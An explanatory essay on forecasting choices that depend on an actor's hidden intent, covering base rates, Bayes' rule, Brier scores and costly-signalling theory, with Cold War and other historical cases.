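# Forecasting decisions that depend on a strategic actor's private intent

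## Events that turn on one actor's undisclosed choice

Forecasters put probabilities on many events that nobody decides. A flood depends on rainfall, snowmelt and the state of the soil, and a hydrologist with a century of river records can estimate how often the water at a given town will pass a given height. An election depends on millions of decisions, and no single voter can choose the result or cancel the election. If a pollster questions a thousand voters, some will mislead and some will later change their minds, but these errors partly cancel out.

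Other events depend on a decision by one person or a small group. A head of state may or may not order an invasion, and the head of an AI company may release a new model in March or hold it back. Whoever gives the order can usually cancel it until it takes effect. Forecasters cannot survey a large group to predict such a decision, and the person who could tell them the answer often has good reason to stay silent or lie. A general wants to surprise the enemy, and a company does not want its rivals to know its release schedule.

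### Capability and intent

An invasion needs an attacker who is able to carry it out and chooses to, conditions that analysts call capability and intent. Capability usually leaves traces that an outsider can often count, such as troops, fuel and runways, but intent may leave no trace outside one person's mind.

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* uses an imaginary briefing to separate matters of fact from predictions about what a country's leaders will do. (Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the US government's main intelligence forecasts.) An officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which a reconnaissance camera has photographed. The officer adds that the field is almost certainly military, which is also a matter of fact, though the evidence makes it only about 90 percent certain. The officer then says that the country could easily lengthen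 the runways and use the field as a strategic base, and that sooner or later it probably will. The terrain supports the claim that the country could do this, but almost nothing supports the prediction that it will, because, as Kent points out, its leaders may not have decided yet.

Forecasters can wrongly predict either action or inaction even when they can see what an actor is capable of. Prospect's *What can intelligence tell us about Putin's intentions?* (2022) compares two Soviet cases. In 1979, Soviet troops massed on the Afghan border. Western agencies did not predict an invasion, since Afghanistan seemed peripheral to Soviet interests and the risks looked high, but the Soviet Union invaded. A year later, Soviet troops moved towards Poland, where the Solidarity movement threatened the communist government. Many observers, recalling Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, expected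 an invasion, but Moscow held back and encouraged a Polish general to take power instead. Observers could use troop positions to narrow down what Moscow could do and how soon, but not to tell whether it would invade.

### Three states of hidden intent

An actor may have already made a decision and be concealing it. On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place strategic missiles in Cuba. Kent (1964) reviews the mistake in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, noting that Soviet leaders had decided months earlier and that the agencies had no information suggesting it. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October proved that the missiles were there. A well-placed spy in Moscow could have revealed the decision while the analysts were still drafting the estimate.

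The actor may also be undecided. Leaders put questions off, and Kent imagined a Soviet leadership that had agreed to "go planless for another six or eighteen months". Leaders also reverse their decisions. Kent compared this to asking an acquaintance about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later. In January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the CIA was still reporting that President Putin had not decided to attack, according to current and former US officials who spoke to The Intercept (2022). Other accounts date the decision earlier.

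The remaining possibility is that the actor's intent is conditional on what others do. According to the September 1962 estimate, a Soviet decision to send light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles to Cuba would depend heavily on whether Moscow believed it could do so without provoking an American military reaction. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, writes of terrorists in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that "the threat they pose depends on us". The hijackers of 11 September 2001, for example, chose aircraft because they had found gaps in aviation defences. Similarly, a company may intend to release a model only if a competitor does so first. Even a forecaster who knew that intent exactly would still have to predict what the competitor would do.

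The line between these states is not sharp, because a leader who has decided can often still cancel, and an undecided leader usually leans one way. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a leader has decided. In March 1951, Kent's office judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When Kent wrote about this more than a decade later, he still left open whether the analysts had lacked information about a Soviet decision or the Soviets had not made one.

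### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a hidden fact that someone could discover, while a mystery has no answer yet because the actor has not decided. The political scientist Joseph Nye explained the difference to a commission on the US intelligence agencies in 1996 (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*). He said a spy could steal the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile, but not the answer to whether Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, would be in power a year later, because Yeltsin did not know it either.

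Better collection therefore helps with secrets but is of limited use with mysteries. More satellites, intercepted messages and agents raise the chance of finding a decision that someone has already made, but they don't guarantee it. According to Prospect, no outside agency had a human source inside the Soviet Politburo at any time in the Cold War. If a leader is still undecided, perfect collection would show which options the leader was weighing and that no order had gone out. That has some value, but it would not show what the leader will choose. To estimate that, the analyst must judge interests, pressures and habits, and Nye thought that much of the good work here came from diverse open sources.

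A conditional intent combines a secret, the rule the actor means to follow, with future events that would trigger it. Treverton's term "mystery" covers this combination, because he applies it to any question whose answer depends on the future interaction of many factors. He calls a question that already has an answer a "puzzle", and warns that even a puzzle may require some thought about motives. Whether Saddam Hussein's Iraq had nuclear or chemical weapons was such a puzzle, and US intelligence focused on technical details and got it wrong. In Smithsonian magazine, Treverton suggests that analysts who had started from Saddam's thinking might have asked whether he feared his neighbours more than the United States, and so boasted of weapons he did not have.

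### Types, base rates and Bayes' rule

In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, private information is what an actor knows about its own aims, beliefs or plans that observers do not. An actor's type is the set of hidden characteristics that determine what it will do. Two governments with identical armies on identical borders may be of different types, one resolved to attack and the other bluffing to win concessions. A type can also be a conditional rule. The concept fits an undecided actor less well, because even the actor may not know some of the dispositions that will produce its decision.

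A forecaster who cannot see the actor's type usually starts with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class, the set of past cases judged similar. If ten of 100 past border disputes ended in an invasion, the base rate is 10 percent. Applying this rate to the next dispute is called taking the outside view, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. A base rate averages over all the types in the reference class, so on its own it gives the same 10 percent for a resolved government and a bluffing one.

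To move from there, the forecaster needs evidence and a rule for weighing it. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described trials at the CIA, where he was then an analyst, of Bayes' rule in its odds form:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds on a hypothesis, before the new evidence, and R is the revised odds after it. L is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

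L = Pr(evidence | war) ÷ Pr(evidence | no war)

A base rate of 10 percent means prior odds of 1 to 9. In Zlotnick's illustration, troops deploy to the border, and the analyst judges this twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. L is therefore 2, the revised odds are 2 to 9, and the probability of war rises to about 18 percent. If a further report is three times as likely under war, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40 percent. The analyst must judge the second ratio in light of the first report, so that he or she does not count two sightings of the same column of tanks twice.

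The value of a piece of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of seeing it before an invasion divided by the probability of seeing it before a bluff. Evidence that is nearly certain to appear before an invasion is worthless if it is equally certain to appear before a bluff. Zlotnick noticed that this happens most often near the climax of a crisis, when threats and military alerts have ruled out a quiet outcome and the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure just short of it. Troop movements are about as likely in either case, so L is close to 1 and the odds barely change. An actor who wants to hide its choice is in effect trying to keep L at 1. The attempt fails if the actor does something whose drawbacks would deter a bluffer, which theorists call a costly signal.

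Bayes' rule is harder to apply when an actor may reconsider or when the actor's choice depends on what others do. If the actor may reconsider, evidence of intent loses value over time. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Whether or not the assurances were honest, the government could later change its policy, so they became weaker evidence of current policy with each month. If the choice depends on what others do, some of the evidence may also influence that choice. President Kennedy warned several times that year against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might raise the odds of deployment, reasoning that a president is more likely to give such warnings when missiles are on the way, but Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would lower those odds. Zlotnick suggested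 that the analyst imagine even odds before the warning and judge directly what the odds should be after it. When the prior odds (P) are 1, the revised odds (R) equal the likelihood ratio (L), so the analyst can use the answer as L in the formula. Zlotnick conceded that this "does violence to the spirit of Bayes", since the analyst is again judging the hypothesis itself.

### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what probability it expressed. After the Yugoslav estimate of 1951, a State Department official asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their answers varied between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20. His later table of agreed terms defined "unlikely" as about one chance in four, which is a good deal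 higher than many readers would assume.

Numerical forecasts can be good in two ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30 percent of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30 percent happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. In the border disputes above, someone who said 10 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all.

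The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities (f) and outcomes (o), with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

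Outcome variance is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the base rate of the event in the whole set. It measures how uncertain the questions were, and the forecaster has no influence over it. For the other two parts, one sorts the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. If group k holds Nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, and a share ōₖ of those events happened, then

discrimination = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

calibration error = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

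Discrimination is large when the groups have very different rates of occurrence, and calibration error is small when each group's rate matches its label. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, calculated these measures for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The outcome variance was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and calibration error 0.016, which gives a Brier score of 0.074. The analysts would have scored 0.240 if they had known the base rate and stated it every time.

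The variance term matters a good deal when events are rare. If one border dispute in ten leads to an invasion, a forecaster who says 10 percent for every dispute scores 0.09. That looks excellent beside the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, but it reflects no ability to tell an invasion from a bluff. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

Brier scores are averages over many forecasts, so the score on a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster gives an invasion 30 percent, another gives it 60 percent, and the invasion happens. Their scores are 0.49 and 0.16, and lower is better, so the second forecaster looks far better. But if events of this sort, on the evidence then available, happen three times in ten, the 30 percent forecast was right and the second forecaster was lucky. The invasion was twice as likely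 under the second forecast as under the first, so by Bayes' rule it only doubles the odds in favor of the second. This holds even if the leader had already decided. An insider could then have said 0 or 100 percent, but the 30 percent describes what an outsider had reason to believe.

Even ten forecasts are a small sample. If ten independent events each have a 30 percent chance, the number that happen will fall outside the range of two to four about three times in ten. Surprise attacks are also rare. As Zlotnick observed of the CIA's trials, the situation a week from today is usually the same as today's, so a method for foreseeing sudden changes has to be used through many uneventful weeks before there are enough changes to judge it by.

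## Why base rates say little about a single choice

### The case for the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew about these teams when he made his own estimate, which was much the same as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

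Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case a fluke. His more general argument is that a large project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too unlikely to plan for. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. A planner who considers the mishaps one at a time will tend to dismiss each of them, but the record of past projects reflects their combined effect. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called neglect of such records "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction". Dan Lovallo, a strategy researcher, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in about 1993. In their 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, they argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that forecasts anchored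 on plans and scenarios are too optimistic.

According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged its members in 2005 to check their estimates against a reference class of comparable projects.

In the late twentieth century, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political events up to five years ahead, and found support for the outside view. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that these experts had trouble beating simple base rates on leader turnover and policy changes. Policy changes are decisions, so this is fairly direct evidence that knowing the details of a case does not readily help a forecaster predict a decision. Tetlock advises forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust it carefully.

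### A worked example

Illness, divorce and bureaucracy can delay any team writing a textbook, so the record of past teams helps predict whether the next one will be late. But whether troops cross a border depends mostly on one decision, and past troop build-ups include some by leaders who had already decided to invade and some by leaders who never would.

Suppose that 20 of 100 past troop build-ups ended in invasion, and that every government is either an invader, which always invades, or a bluffer, which never does. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will give every build-up a 20 percent chance of invasion. If the next 100 build-ups have the same mix, these forecasts will be perfectly calibrated but will not distinguish invaders from bluffers at all. Their Brier score will equal the outcome variance, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The forecasts are useful to a defence ministry budgeting for invasions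 over many build-ups, but much less useful to an embassy deciding whether to evacuate this week. An embassy that leaves only when the probability passes 50 percent will stay for all 100 build-ups, including the 20 that end in invasion.

The forecaster may also have an indicator, such as field hospitals moving up behind the troops, that appears in 90 percent of invaders' build-ups and 10 percent of bluffers'. In 100 build-ups it will appear 26 times, 18 times among invaders and 8 times among bluffers. The probability of invasion when it appears is therefore 18/26, or 69 percent. Only 2 of the other 74 build-ups are by invaders, so the probability when it is absent is about 3 percent. The expected Brier score falls to 0.075, and the improvement comes entirely from discrimination. The embassy would now evacuate 26 times, in 18 of the 20 invasions and in 8 false alarms.

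These gains depend on how often bluffers show the indicator, and bluffers who want their threats to work have a reason to copy it. In the table, the invaders' rate stays at 90 percent while the bluffers' rate varies.

| Bluffers who show the indicator | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% | 0.075 |
| 30% | 43% | 3% | 0.122 |
| 50% | 31% | 5% | 0.143 |
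| 70% | 24% | 8% | 0.155 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

The gain from using the indicator falls by more than half when 30 percent of bluffers show it, and disappears when 90 percent do. At 90 percent, a forecaster who doesn't notice the copying and still says 69 percent when the indicator is present and 3 percent when it is absent scores about 0.38, where lower is better. That is much worse than using the base rate, which scores 0.16, or always saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25.

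In this example the base rate accurately summarizes what an outsider knows before seeing any evidence about the particular government. Its only failing is that it does not distinguish one build-up from another. The forecaster cannot fix this by narrowing the reference class to governments that have resolved to attack, where the rate is 100 percent, because whether a government belongs to that class is the private information the forecaster lacks.

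### When the base rate is itself uncertain

The forecaster in the example knew the true rate and knew that it would hold. With real decisions, even calibration can fail.

One reason is that comparable cases are scarce. If 20 of 100 past build-ups ended in invasion, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 13 to 29 percent. If only 2 of 10 did, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent, which rules out very little. Sometimes the record contains no occurrences. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, but few people would conclude that the probability is zero. When Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 forecasters in 1997 how likely such use was in the next ten years, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 5 percent and the others gave 13 percent. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better, but an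 attack would have reversed the ranking.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique" in this sense, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They thought an expert had to rely on the details of the case for these problems. They also suggested a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. The costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets may be comparable. Similarly, a forecaster who finds no precedent for a particular invasion might still count how often the same leader has carried out public threats.

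A forecaster can also have too many reference classes. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher estimating the sales of a new book, who could compare it with all hardcover novels, books on the same topic, or earlier books by the same author. The broadest class has the most data but includes books that barely resemble this one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best class here, but that choice rests on judgment rather than statistics.

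The choice of which cases to count can change a base rate substantially. The observers who wrongly expected a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1980 had in mind two precedents that had both ended in invasion. If they had included Poland in October 1956, when Soviet troops advanced on Warsaw and then halted, the rate would have been two in three. Tetlock and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing which countries to ask about in a study of nuclear proliferation. Of the 21 candidates on their 1988 list, three became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14 percent. If the list had included 200 states, most of which had no prospect of building a bomb, the same three would have made the rate 1.5 percent.

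Evidence about the case at hand can widen such disagreements. One forecaster might use all build-ups, with a base rate of 10 percent, and another only build-ups by the same state, with a base rate of 40 percent. Both then see the indicator from the example in its original form, which is nine times as likely from an invader as from a bluffer. The first forecaster moves to 50 percent and the second to 86 percent, so the gap between them grows from 30 to 36 percentage points. Only much stronger evidence would bring them closer together. With a likelihood ratio of 100, their estimates would be 92 and 99 percent.

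Base rates also go out of date when the leader or the circumstances change. If a new government or a weakened neighbour raises the share of invaders from 20 to 40 percent, a forecaster who keeps saying 20 percent will get a Brier score of 0.28 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. One decision may also change the odds of another. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and Pakistan followed the same year. A rate calculated per country treats the two decisions as independent, although Pakistan's test was presumably much more likely once India had tested.

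### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best available test of base rates against human judgment on outcomes that change slowly. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or particular regions secede. In each field, the researchers compared experts, defined as those who had worked on the subject professionally, with well-educated generalists. By 2022 they could score all the forecasts.

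The benchmark was a hypothetical forecaster who always stated the base rate for the period in question. The researchers calculated these rates afterwards from what happened, which gave the benchmark an unfair advantage.

| Outcome and years ahead | Base rate | Brier score of the base rate | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
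| Nuclear status, 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, almost no country changed its nuclear status, and forecasts from the base rate were as accurate as the experts'. When change is this rare, a forecaster who knows only the record and expects little to change will be right nearly every time. Over longer periods there were more changes to predict, and the experts did better than the base rate.

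The proliferation experts' advantage over the non-experts was almost entirely in discrimination. Averaged over the three periods, both groups were very well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 for the experts and 0.003 for the non-experts, but discrimination was 0.046 for the experts and 0.023 for the non-experts. At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 percent from the non-experts. The experts also did not simply raise the alarm more often, since they were wrong 23 percent of the time when they put a probability above 50 percent, compared with 45 percent for the non-experts.

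Experts forecast border changes no better than non-experts, though both groups beat the base rate. The researchers suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb is better understood than the politics behind border changes.

That explanation also limits what the study implies about hidden choices. A weapons programme takes years and needs facilities that outsiders can often detect. The researchers think four questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' judgments: whether the state has an active programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. Much of this was public knowledge, and much of it changed slowly, so the experts could sort countries into likely and unlikely proliferators without guessing what a leader would decide on a given day. India was a partial exception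 because it had already exploded a device in 1974, so its question depended mainly on a choice, but it was only one of 21 countries.

The evidence is also thin. Only 15 forecasters counted as proliferation experts, and only three countries changed status. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers had picked slow-moving outcomes to give long-range forecasters a chance. Still, the study refutes the claim that nobody can improve on a base rate over such periods.

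### What counts as an outside view

Forecasters often say "outside view" when they have not counted any past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected to this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had heard people use the term for things such as extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His rough guess was that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were giving these other methods credibility that only reference classes had earned. For instance, someone who lowers an estimate to correct for a bias has usually chosen the size of the correction by intuition.

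The post opens with a remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability after machines reach human level), so anyone trying to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo answered that this was backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes as such, but proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using.

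Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI, doubted that this would help, because people could relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. He proposed a test in which the forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Many predictions about leaders would fail this test. Two or three earlier crises that happened to end the same way are precedents worth thinking about, but they don't provide a useful base rate.

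Others defended the phrase. One reviewer said that people misuse many good concepts and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reader found it useful to distinguish reasoning from patterns, which could keep the name "outside", from reasoning about mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by the original one, doubting that what these methods share makes them reliable. The milder proposal seems enough for forecasts of a single decision if the forecaster answers the question with a count. "Leaders rarely start wars" could refer to wars per year, per border dispute or per build-up, and these rates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

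### When to leave the base rate, and how far

A base rate helps in forecasting a single choice mainly by keeping forecasters from trusting a persuasive story too much. Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. In a 1982 experiment, professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend diplomatic relations. Their average estimate was more than three times that of other forecasters, who were asked about a suspension of relations from any cause. An account of a leader's pride, grievances and ambitions can likewise make a choice seem more likely than it is. A forecaster who starts from a base rate of 20 percent at least has to justify raising the estimate to 80.

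Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for the size of the move when the forecast is a quantity:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the outcomes. In the example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he or she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough substitute for ρ, and the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies. An editor who could do no better than chance would have a ρ of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book.

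The same question can be asked about decisions: how often could a forecaster pick out the invader, given the evidence on one past invader and one past bluffer with the names removed? In the build-up example, a forecaster who used the indicator, and guessed when both or neither showed it, would be right 90 percent of the time. Once bluffers show it as often as invaders do, that figure drops to 50 percent, and the indicator gives no reason to depart from the base rate.

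For a yes-or-no event, Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a forecast from the base rate. A forecast that starts at 20 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50 percent and a ratio of 36 to reach 90 percent. A forecaster who moves from 20 to 90 percent is therefore claiming that invaders would produce this evidence 36 times as often as bluffers, and should be able to explain why.

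Often the forecaster is unsure of the ratio itself. Suppose it seems equally likely that 10 percent or 90 percent of bluffers show an indicator, and then the indicator appears. The forecast would be 69 percent if the share were known to be 10 percent, and 20 percent if it were known to be 90 percent. The correct forecast is 31 percent, below the simple average of about 45, because the indicator's appearance makes it more likely that bluffers commonly show it and that it is therefore weak evidence of intent.

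## What signals reveal about intent

### Why an actor's word is weak evidence

Asking a government what it will do usually yields weak evidence. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), using an example in which two sides divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. If each side knew the other's costs, they could settle on one of these splits. But a side that convinced the other that war would cost it nothing could hold out for at least $50, so each has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

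Fearon then lets one state choose how much territory to seize after the other has announced what it would fight for. If a firm announcement led the first state to seize less, the second state would make one whether or not it meant to fight. The first state would therefore learn nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war would be the same as without it. Theorists call a statement cheap talk when it carries no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false, and in this model such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

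On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where leaders had expected Russia to give such a warning even if it was bluffing.

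Governments also hide strength and resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this improvement, but Russia had no reason to believe an announcement alone. States that reveal their military plans also risk losing the advantage those plans provide.

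Talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a quantity that the receiver does not. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only a range containing the true value. The sender can reveal more in equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

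Suppose an ally faces a threat whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its patron wants to send a matching number of battalions, but the ally always wants 10 more, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number sent and the number it wants. The ally would inflate an exact figure, but the patron can trust a report of "below 30" or "above 30", to which it responds with 15 or 65 battalions. At a threat of exactly 30, the ally wants 40 battalions, which is halfway between the two responses, so it prefers 15 when the threat is smaller and 65 when it is larger, and has no reason to lie. If the ally wanted only 2 extra battalions, its reports could distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, its reports could not convey any information about the size of the threat.

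*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a proof by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh that cheap talk about several issues can be informative where cheap talk about one would not be. A government can exaggerate how much it cares about a port, but saying it cares more about the port than about an island weakens its claim to the island.

### When a signal separates the types

A signal distinguishes between types of actor only if some of them would rather not send it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this could work when employers cannot observe an applicant's productivity. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not study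 if 2 − y is less than 1, and the more productive workers will study if 2 − y/2 is more than 1. Any y between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, so education can reveal productivity perfectly even if it teaches nothing useful.

In an international crisis, actors may all lose the same amount by sending a signal but gain different amounts from convincing the opponent. Suppose a bluffer would gain 4 and a resolved actor, who cares more about the disputed territory, would gain 10. Each sends the signal if the gain exceeds the loss. Suppose also that 20 percent of actors are resolved.

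| Cost of signal | Resolved actor's net gain | Bluffer's net gain | Who sends it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the actor is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Both | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Resolved actor only | Infinite if sent, 0 if not | 100% if sent, 0% if not |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Neither | 1 for silence | 20% |

When sending the signal lowers an actor's payoff by 6, only the resolved type gains by sending it, so the types separate. At 3 and at 12 they pool, meaning that both types behave alike and a forecaster cannot tell them apart. A forecaster who takes silence as a sign of weakness will be right at 6 but wrong at 12, because at 12 even a resolved actor would stay silent.

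The first row assumes that a signal still convinces the opponent when every bluffer sends it, but a careful opponent would believe it less. Suppose instead that the actor's benefit is proportional to the probability of resolve that the opponent infers. A bluffer then breaks even on a cost of 3 when that probability is 75 percent, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. If the base rate is above 75 percent, every bluffer can profitably send the signal and the likelihood ratio is still 1. If the base rate is 20 percent, bluffers would lose by sending the signal if they all sent it, so in equilibrium only one in twelve does. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the signal raises the forecast from 20 to 75 percent. A signal that costs less than the benefit of being fully believed can therefore be informative when most actors are bluffing.

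### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they later back down. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television in October 1962, for instance, he could expect to lose support at home if he then gave in. Theorists call such losses audience costs. A company's public pledge ties its hands only if someone would punish the company for breaking it. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front, for example to move troops, and cannot recover it whatever they do next.

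In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made backing down damaging may have to fight if the opponent does not give way.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by whether the actor incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat. The four resulting types are tied hands, sunk costs, instalment costs, which the actor will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can partly or wholly offset by carrying out the threat.

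If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. Observers may give these payments less weight than money already spent, because they are in the future and the United States might stop making them.

Kennedy's evacuation of the families of American personnel at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba was a reducible cost. It was disruptive, but it would have reduced the harm to the United States in a war by keeping civilians out of danger. A bluffer would face the same disruption without that benefit. Quek uses such measures to explain why governments often signal with fairly small sacrifices that do little to improve their chances in battle. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly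 before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to propose a settlement. Khrushchev learned at about the same time that US forces had gone on a higher alert and that an invasion might be close, so it's hard to tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

Real signals often combine several of these costs. Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. A government pays to mobilise troops whether or not it fights, and once they are in place it may find fighting more attractive than backing down.

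### Which costs people find convincing

In December 2017, Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had paid the cost and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

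| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a threat with a cost of 10 was significantly more credible than one with no cost. For the fourth, instalment costs, the difference was 0.35 points and could easily be due to chance. A cost of 2 made threats more credible only when it was reducible. For the other mechanisms, average credibility was slightly lower than at zero cost, though these differences could also be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and participants could see from the scale that X had chosen a much lower cost than it could have.

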